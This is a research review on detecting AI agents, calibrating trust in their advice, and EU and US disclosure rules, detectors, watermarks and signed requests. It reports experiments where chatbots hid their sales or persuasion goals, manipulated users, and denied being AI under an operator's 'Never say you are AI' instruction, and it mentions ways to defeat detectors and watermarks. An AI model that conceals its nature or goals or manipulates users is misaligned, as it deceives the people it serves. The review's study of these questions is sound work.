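The closest evidence on false accusations in conversation comes from the experiment by Yan and colleagues. Untrained people said that 217 of 685 AI teammates and 245 of 887 human teammates were AI. Of these 462 accusations, 47% were right. AIs made up 44% of the teammates, so accusing teammates at random would have worked almost as well.

Accusations become less reliable as AIs become rarer. Suppose people meet 1,000 partners online, 100 of whom are AIs. At Yan and colleagues' rates, they would accuse about 32 AIs and 248 humans of being AI, so 11% of the accusations would be right. If 500 of the partners were AIs, they would accuse about 158 AIs and 138 humans, and 53% of the accusations would be right.

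The general formula, where b is the share of partners who are AIs, is:

share of accusations that are right = (b × hit rate) ÷ [b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false alarm rate]

The table applies it to three experiments, the second of which used written doctor-patient exchanges and the third portraits. The table assumes that people accuse at the same rates however common AIs are, although people who expected few AIs would probably accuse less often.

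| What people judged | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accusations right, 100 AIs in 1,000 | Accusations right, 500 AIs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat, no lesson | 31.7% | 27.6% | 11% | 53% |
| Written exchanges, no tip | 32.2% | 22.2% | 14% | 59% |
| Written exchanges, after a tip | 51.7% | 15.4% | 27% | 77% |
| Portraits, before a lesson | 57% | 22% | 22% | 72% |
| Portraits, after a lesson | 79% | 37% | 19% | 68% |

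The tip about AI patients roughly doubled the share of accusations that would be correct where AIs are rare, but nearly three in four would still be wrong. After the portrait lesson, a slightly smaller share of people's accusations were correct, although their d' had risen. They caught more synthetic faces, but the number of real faces they accused rose by a larger proportion.

If one chat partner in ten is an AI, people must be more than nine times as likely to accuse an AI as a human before most of their accusations are right. In live chat, they were 1.15 times as likely. The five frequent ChatGPT users in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 93% of AI articles and mislabelled 4% of human ones, which made them about 23 times as likely to accuse an AI article as a human one. At that rate, 72% of their accusations would be right even if only one article in ten were written by AI. But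 they were judging long articles, and they had a skill that no short lesson has yet given ordinary people.

The errors would affect some people more than others. Yan and colleagues' participants took quick, scripted or unconversational replies as signs of an AI. Disagreement also stood out in their reasons for suspecting an AI or for judgements that proved wrong. People who type quickly, write formally or argue with the group may therefore attract more suspicion. Lessons that list quick or scripted replies as warning signs could make this worse.

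### What excess suspicion costs

Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the chance that the partner is an AI, multiplied by the harm of missing one, is greater than the chance that the partner is human, multiplied by the harm of wrongly accusing one. In the example with 100 AIs, participants accuse 248 humans for every 32 AIs, so missing an AI would have to be about eight times as harmful as accusing a human. Without any judgement, it would have to be nine times as harmful, so the participants' suspicions hardly change the decision.

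Hanging up on a caller who claims to be from the bank, then ringing the bank on a number from its website, passes this test easily. It delays a genuine employee by a few minutes and could protect the customer's savings. Removing someone from a forum as a bot, or rejecting a job applicant because a cover letter sounds artificial, is much harder to justify, because the person may have no way to prove that they wrote the words themselves.

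Yan and colleagues collected the judgements after the chats had ended, so their experiment can't show how people react to being wrongly accused. But readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiments judged senders harshly when they knew an AI had written the message, and they would presumably judge wrongly suspected senders in much the same way.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject information they need. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that disbelieving the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who rejects the evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work may go unvaccinated, which they consider more harmful than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. They also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

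General distrust also helps people who want to escape blame. Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that an AI made it, and the claim becomes more believable as listeners grow more doubtful of real speech. This benefit is sometimes called the "liar's dividend". Players of Müller and Choong's listening game mistook more than a third of real clips for synthetic ones, even though no lesson had told them to be more suspicious. The game did not test whether a false denial would work.

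## Once people know they are dealing with an AI agent, do they trust it the right amount?

People who know they are talking to an AI still often follow its wrong advice or its sales pitch, and sometimes reject advice that would have helped them. Telling them it is an AI usually makes little difference, but telling them what its operator wants can make a large one. Lessons about AI have improved people's behaviour in some experiments and made them reject good advice in others. Most of these experiments used AI chatbots, so they are more relevant to AI agents than the research on news and images. But the chats lasted minutes rather than weeks, and in some experiments people only read advice an AI had written earlier.

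### What the right amount means

Engineers studied trust in machines such as autopilots long before chatbots existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Relying on a system too much is "misuse", and rejecting what it can do is "disuse". Trust can differ from reliance, which is behaviour rather than an attitude. For example, a customer who distrusts a booking assistant may still use it because nobody answers the phone.

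Researchers usually measure reliance by giving people a mixture of right and wrong advice and recording which advice they follow.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. The two rates need to be read together, like hit rates and false alarm rates.

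People can follow correct AI advice and still get the answer wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz questions. Students followed correct advice and answered correctly in 65 of them, but in another 66 they followed correct advice and answered incorrectly.

People also have to consider whose instructions an AI agent follows and what it does with the information they give it. The table above can't show this, because a paid hotel recommendation isn't a wrong answer. Researchers instead measure how often people do what the agent's operator wants.

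### Being told that it is an AI

An early experiment found that telling people they were dealing with a bot could leave them worse off. In a 2019 study, the computer scientist Talal Rahwan and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray each other. Betrayal earns more in the short run, but both players earn more in the long run if they keep cooperating. According to Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, a bot that posed as a human was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate. When players knew it was a bot, they cooperated less than they did with another human, although the bot's strategy was better for both sides. Telling players that people did better when they treated the bot as a human had no effect.

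Labeling a modern language model's message as AI-written seems to change little about how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the label made no significant difference.

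The persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested labels in live chat. Each of its 1,500 British participants exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

| What people saw | Average change in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
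| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 97.8% of people who saw it alone remembered it afterwards. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The instructions gave them more to go on, by revealing which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had orders to hide its goal. People who read the instructions were more aware that somebody was trying to persuade them, argued back more in their own minds, and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they didn't cut the conversation short.

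This is good evidence that information about an agent's loyalties affects people more than the fact that it is an AI. It doesn't show that their trust became better calibrated. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some people may have resisted sound arguments. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that telling people an AI may hold values reduced their reliance on it, which helps only if they had relied on it too much.

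Labels may matter more when people don't already know that AI is involved. For example, readers in Zhu and Molnar's study thought less of a friend after learning that an AI had written the friend's message.

### Being told that it is selling something

A warning about sales had less effect than the policy chatbot's instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would take one 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people named the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no promotion.

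| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

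The warning and labels roughly doubled people's accuracy, but the 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices could be due to chance.

Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had picked those books at random. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When the researchers then explained the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels throughout. This suggests that many people in that group hadn't thought about what the labels meant.

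The policy chatbot's instructions may have worked better than the shop's warning because they were more specific. They revealed the chatbot's position and that it had been told to hide its goal, whereas the shop warned only that its chatbot would promote some products, which shoppers might expect. The policy experiment measured opinions and the shop experiment measured purchases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

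### Lessons and warnings about mistakes

A short text about AI can make people reject good advice along with bad. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two. Sensitivity (d') measures how well the students could tell right advice from wrong.

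| | Brief introduction | Longer lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Appropriate decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The small drop in over-reliance could be due to chance, while the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT without helping them see when it was wrong, much as some media literacy lessons make people doubt true news. The estimates are rough because there were only 36 students. Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't go on to solve the puzzle, succeeding in only 22 of 69 cases.

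Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru mention an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it identified when to doubt the AI.

Aids that appear with the advice have a similar weakness. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many objects were in photographed jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. The first answers show when people disagreed with the AI, which is the only time they had to choose whom to believe.

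Some people saw a disclaimer telling them to check the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and some got hints instead of an answer. These aids reduced over-reliance but mostly reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to follow the AI, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice.

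Links to sources look more promising than explanations for helping people trust AI the right amount. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. With a source, people can check a claim elsewhere, as in lateral reading, instead of relying on more of the AI's own words.

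### Lessons that include practice

Two more practical lessons changed what people did with an AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils practised judging whether a prompt would get a useful answer from a chatbot and whether the answer met their goal. Two days later, they and an untrained group, 116 pupils in all, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

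| | Untrained pupils | Trained pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and did slightly better on the problems. They seem to have become more doubtful mainly where doubt was justified, although the test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones was inconclusive. Classes had the workshop according to the school's timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

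The other lesson taught people how developers train an AI. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had American adults play the part of a language model, guessing the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that people would prefer. The lesson included examples of manipulation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for a charity donation, one asked for money without giving a cause, and one promoted "Featured" hotels while helping with a booking. The agents adapted their approach to each person's demographic details.

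Trained people had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference.

The lesson may have helped people tell good requests from bad ones. Among those who paid, trained people gave more on average than untrained people to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But fewer trained people gave to the charity at all, so the lesson also made people harder to persuade when the request was good.

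### Does knowing more make people overconfident?

People who know more about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5. People without AI had averaged 9.5 in an earlier study. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI highly overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21) and did no better on the problems. The overall pattern was the same in a second study of 452 people, even though the researchers paid them for accurate self-assessments.

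*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-made videos, except that people who reported more AI literacy were also better at judging the videos. They still overestimated their ability more than people who reported less AI literacy.

These findings don't show that lessons cause overconfidence. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. In both studies, people rated their own knowledge, so those who think highly of themselves would tend to score high on both literacy and overconfidence. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own use of AI didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. Robin Welsch, one of Fernandes's co-researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

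Experts in a subject can trust AI too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors rejected correct AI advice about teaching more often than members of the public did with three of the four kinds of advice.

### Noticing manipulation: the AI Watchdog study

People who know they are talking to an AI, and that it makes mistakes, may still not notice when it manipulates them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested ways to help. In it, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried one of five manipulative techniques: flattering the person, favouring one brand, claiming human memories or feelings, slipping in a topic nobody had raised, or giving harmful advice, such as including client names in the presentation. After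 each attempt, people chose whether to follow its suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. A control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the five techniques beforehand, a form of prebunking, and one of these also wrote a manipulative message. The last two groups had an animated dog beside the chat that barked and asked a question to make them think again when a separate AI detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

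| Help people received | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced how often they followed manipulative suggestions, by 18 percentage points. Half of the control group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, but it didn't significantly help.

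No form of help significantly increased flagging, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. People who got the dismissable warning resisted more manipulation but didn't report noticing more of it afterwards.

The briefing results matter most for public education, but they are uncertain. Both briefings lowered the share of suggestions people followed by about 12 percentage points (an effect size of about 0.65), but with 30 people per group, this narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger study might well find that a briefing helps, at least for the half hour or so after people read it.

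The experiment also couldn't show whether people's trust became better calibrated. The researchers counted only the suggestions that came with manipulation, so they would have missed it if the warnings made people reject honest suggestions too. The dog also barked at about four messages per person that the script had not marked as manipulative. Following a suggestion wasn't always a mistake either, since a flattering message can contain a sensible idea. The hotel choice is better evidence because people could check the prices and ratings themselves. But they didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it, so they had little reason to check.

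People may give in even when they notice manipulation. In the Watchdog study, participants flagged an AI's claims to have human feelings more often than any other technique, yet followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering their shopping still often bought what it promoted.

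### Is this easier to teach than recognising an AI?

The experiments measured what people know or notice, how they feel about the AI, and what they do. These outcomes don't always change together.

| Lesson or warning | Knowledge or noticing | Attitude to the AI | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT | Felt better informed about how it works | Not measured | Rejected more right answers |
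| School workshop | Judged answers more accurately | Not compared with untrained pupils | Asked more follow-up questions |
| Playing a language model | Rated own AI literacy higher | Trust fell as much as in the control group | Gave in to the agent less often |
| Briefing on manipulation | No significant change | No significant difference in trust | No significant change |
| Dismissable warning | No significant change | No significant difference in trust | Followed fewer manipulative suggestions |
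| Chatbot's instructions | More aware of persuasion | Colder | Opinions changed about half as much |

Judged by behaviour, the dismissable warning succeeded and the Estonian lesson failed, but a survey that only asked people whether they felt better informed would have shown the reverse.

Education is probably better at teaching people how much to trust an AI agent than at teaching them to recognise one. The French workshop and the lesson on how developers train an AI both improved people's behaviour in live chats with an AI, which no lesson in recognising AIs has yet clearly done. The evidence is thin, though, because nobody tested people more than two days after a lesson, and people dealt with an unfamiliar agent only once.

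One reason for cautious optimism is that operators may find it harder to hide their influence than to hide an AI's identity. They can easily make an AI seem more human with a persona prompt. But when Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its sales pitch, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. If lessons taught people to spot an obvious sales pitch, some operators would have to use a subtler, less effective one. This inference rests on a single experiment, and 40.7% is still about twice the share expected by chance.

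People can also act on doubts about an AI's advice without accusing anyone. Someone who compares two hotels' ratings before booking loses only a minute if the agent was honest. Public education can therefore teach habits, such as checking prices elsewhere or asking who pays for a recommendation. These habits should go out of date more slowly than a list of signs that a speaker is an AI.

Asking an agent about its goal may not reveal it, because the agent may have been instructed to conceal it, as the policy chatbot was. The disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence came from the researchers, who knew its instructions and had no reason to lie about them. An operator who wants to mislead people could publish false instructions, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

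## Can disclosure rules and technical checks identify AI agents more reliably than people do?

They can, but mostly when the operator cooperates. A notice, watermark or digital signature can identify an AI far more reliably than people do by listening or reading, but someone has to supply it, and scammers have good reason not to. Detectors don't need the operator's help, but they make mistakes and can do worse on output from new AI models.

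| Means | What it can establish | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That the other party is an AI, and sometimes whom it acts for | The operator and the AI's developer |
| Detector | That a text, image or recording is probably AI-made | Nobody |
| Watermark or content credential | That a particular company's AI helped to make an item | The company whose AI made it |
| Signed request | That a visit to a website came from a recognised agent | The agent's provider |
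| Personhood credential | That a human obtained the credential | The human and whoever issues it |
| Phishing-resistant login | That a website is the one where the person registered | The person and the website |

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers AI agents in general. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties of "providers", who develop AI systems or have them developed and offer them under their own name, and "deployers", who use the systems in their work.

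| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

All three duties now apply. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

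Under EU rules, people must be told at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, limit that exception to cases where an average person would have "almost no doubt left", according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

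According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), providers can't rely on a sentence in the terms and conditions, or on calling the system an "assistant", to tell people they are dealing with an AI. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's regulator, adds that the system must answer clearly when somebody asks whether it is an AI. Under these rules, the agent that rang Gooley about a solar battery would have had to say, without being asked, that it was an AI and which company it was calling for.

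The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines threaten a company with a known address much more than an anonymous scammer. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers, so they don't have to label their deepfakes.

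In the United States, the rules vary by state and often cover less. California's 2019 bot law requires disclosure only when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive a person to encourage a sale or influence an election, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it if the customer asks. It also requires a prominent notice in some riskier interactions, such as those about health, money or legal services, even if nobody asks, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

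Most of the newer state laws are about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires providers to remind users at set intervals that they are not talking to a human. California's law has applied since January 2026 and, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026), lets people sue. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

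These companion chatbot laws wouldn't cover most of the agents that people might mistake for a human caller. Washington's, for example, excludes systems used only for customer service (The National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). People who use a companion app usually know that they are talking to an AI, at least at first.

### Do AIs disclose themselves in practice?

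*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents before the European disclosure duty took effect and found that most did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AIs. Platforms that sell agents to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. One product, BrowserUse, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. In the study, 784 people from 49 countries wrote or spoke the question they would ask a possible AI in situations such as a bank's customer-service chat. The researchers gave each model a role without mentioning disclosure, then asked it the most direct of these questions. Only a clear statement that the model was an AI counted as disclosure.

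The 17 text models disclosed that they were AIs between 8% and 92% of the time, and the six speech models between 10% and 57%. Models from the same company could differ greatly, with GPT-4o at 13% and GPT-5.1 at 86%. The wording of the question affected these rates more than the choice of model did. The models were also less likely to say they were AIs in scenarios such as scams and fake dating profiles than in customer service, so their answers were less reliable in the situations where people most need the truth.

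An operator can suppress disclosure with one sentence. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best performers, disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time without an assigned role, but less than 5% of the time after the instruction "Never say you are AI." In an earlier test, reported in *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tried to counter such instructions by adding one to always disclose when asked, but disclosure stayed below 25%.

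Whether it is worth asking callers if they are AIs depends on these rates. If half of all callers are AIs and 92% of those admit it, AIs make up only 7% of the callers who don't say they are AIs. If just 8% admit it, AIs make up 48% of the remaining callers, almost the same share as before asking.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build honesty about being an AI into the model itself. Anyone who puts an AI into a product can leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. Developers could train models to treat this honesty as a rule that no operator can override, as they already do with some safety rules. This would make deception harder for anyone who rents a model from a large company, but someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers could still train the honesty away.

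It would also help only people who ask. In *RealityTest*, 31% of the questions people asked were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI, even though the researchers had told them to find out. A law like Utah's, which mostly depends on the customer asking, will miss many people. The European rule is better in this respect because the notice comes before anyone has to ask.

Both tests took place before August 2026, so models may disclose more now. The clearest evidence since then concerns a related duty, which requires providers to mark AI-made output and give people a way to detect the marks. The publication Indicator found that seven providers apparently had no public detector (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Only one of the available detectors recognised every image made by its own company's AI. Some of the seven providers may have been within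 the grace period for older systems, which lasted until 2 December.

### How accurate are detectors?

A detector takes a text, image or recording and gives either a verdict on whether an AI made it or a score for how likely that is. Most detectors are AI systems trained on labelled examples. They work without the operator's help, which is their main advantage.

Technical checks can outperform people on the same material. In the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, two detectors classified 88% of texts correctly, compared with 59% for people. But if such a detector is equally accurate on human and AI text, and one text in ten is AI-made, only 45% of the texts it flags will be AI-made.

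A lower false alarm rate helps, but the number of false alarms also depends on how many texts people check. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts would still flag 10,000 in every million. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), OpenAI raised this problem in 2024 when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it.

A detector's accuracy on one set of texts also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. The Reuters Institute reports that detectors can fail on output from new models, on AI text reworked to sound human, and when human writing changes. Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of Indicator, tried to fool a detector called Pangram. In preliminary tests, it was more likely to mistake AI text for human writing if the text rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic words. An operator can likewise run different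 versions of a text through a detector until one passes.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. Some failed to identify AI-generated speech, although all recognised a real recording of a reporter. Most detectors failed to flag real photographs partly altered with AI, including a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

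The errors were therefore the opposite of those made by people in the portrait lesson, who caught more fakes but also judged more real faces to be fake. A detector that errs this way rarely flags genuine items, so it is safer to act on when it flags something as fake, but its verdict of "real" is weak reassurance.

Live conversation is harder for detectors to classify. Chat messages are often short, so there is little text to analyze. On the telephone, a detector has to classify the voice while the caller is still talking, which Gausen and colleagues describe as an open problem because of the delay and computing power involved. Detectors also can't identify whom an AI works for.

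### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds as its model produces text, images or sound. As Nemecek and colleagues explain, a model writing text usually has several suitable words to choose from at each point, and the company uses a secret key to make it slightly favour some of them. Readers don't notice this, but a detector with the same key can count how often the favoured words appear.

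Google has used a text watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic said in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would add a watermark based on the same approach to all its text, and that users would not be able to turn it off.

A simplified, invented example shows why the length of the text matters. Suppose that the key favours half of all words, so a human writer uses a favoured word 50% of the time by chance, while the AI does so 60% of the time. In a text of n words, the AI uses 0.1n more favoured words than a human on average. The number in human texts varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. The gap between AI and human, counted in standard deviations, is therefore:

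0.1n ÷ 0.5√n = 0.2√n

| Length | Favoured words, human average | Favoured words, AI average | Gap in standard deviations | Human texts with at least the AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 12.5 | 15 | 1 | About 16% |
| 100 words | 50 | 60 | 2 | About 2% |
| 400 words | 200 | 240 | 4 | About 3 in 100,000 |

A detector could give little indication of whether AI wrote a 25-word chat reply but an almost certain result for a long email. It could also analyze an agent's replies from a whole conversation together if someone saved and submitted them.

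The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or short factual answers. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models and found that detection on code was close to chance. The EU doesn't require providers to mark source code.

A text watermark usually survives light editing, but paraphrasing or translating the text weakens it greatly and can remove it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude that no text watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. They propose certifying how well a watermark works under stated conditions, rather than promising that it will always survive.

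A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI helped write the text. It doesn't prove that an agent sent the text, because a person who writes an email and asks Claude to improve it may get the same mark. Failing to find a watermark proves nothing, because the text may be too short for a detectable one, or somebody may have rewritten it or used a model without a watermark.

Outsiders also can't check how well the watermarks in Claude and Gemini work. Anthropic promised a public detection service, but Nemecek and colleagues had to test the open version because no public tool could examine the watermarks in those products. Watermarks also raise a privacy concern. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could give each customer a separate key and trace text to a customer by checking which key fits. Anthropic says its watermark can't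 be traced to a person, but nobody outside the company can confirm that.

### Content credentials

Images, video and sound files can also carry a signed record of where they came from. The software that makes a file attaches information about how the file was made and adds a digital signature using a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the record. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

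A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered the record since. It doesn't show that the contents are true, and the record can be missing from a screenshot or a new copy saved by an app. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore recommends using both signed information and an invisible watermark, according to the law firm PLMJ.

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the marks help people only if the platforms where they see pictures and videos can read them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results of a March 2026 test in which a reporter posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

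| Platform | Share of AI-made items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

The test was easy because the items came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and nobody was trying to hide their origin. Every platform except Instagram had improved since a similar test the previous October.

One reason for the gaps is that companies record the information in different places. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Meta's AI marked its images with a label developed by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The AI Act calls for marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (readable by different companies' systems). IPTC says no technique yet meets all four criteria.

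Credentials attached to files do little to identify an AI agent in conversation, because knowing where an account's profile picture came from doesn't show whether a person or an agent is writing its messages.

### Signed requests from agents

Many AI agents that browse the web identify themselves to websites by sending a name with each request, but anyone can copy that name. Some operators also publish the internet addresses their agents use, but these may belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. Digital signatures are harder to fake.

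The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a way to sign requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, published a working draft in September, so the standard isn't final. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
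2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address and checks that it fits the signature.
4. If it does, the website can recognise the agent by its address and decide whether to admit it, slow it down or block it.

An impostor can't forge a provider's signature without the provider's private key. But someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it until the signature expires, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

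According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that whoever controls a web address vouches for the key, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody has authorised what it is doing. The provider can abandon the address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

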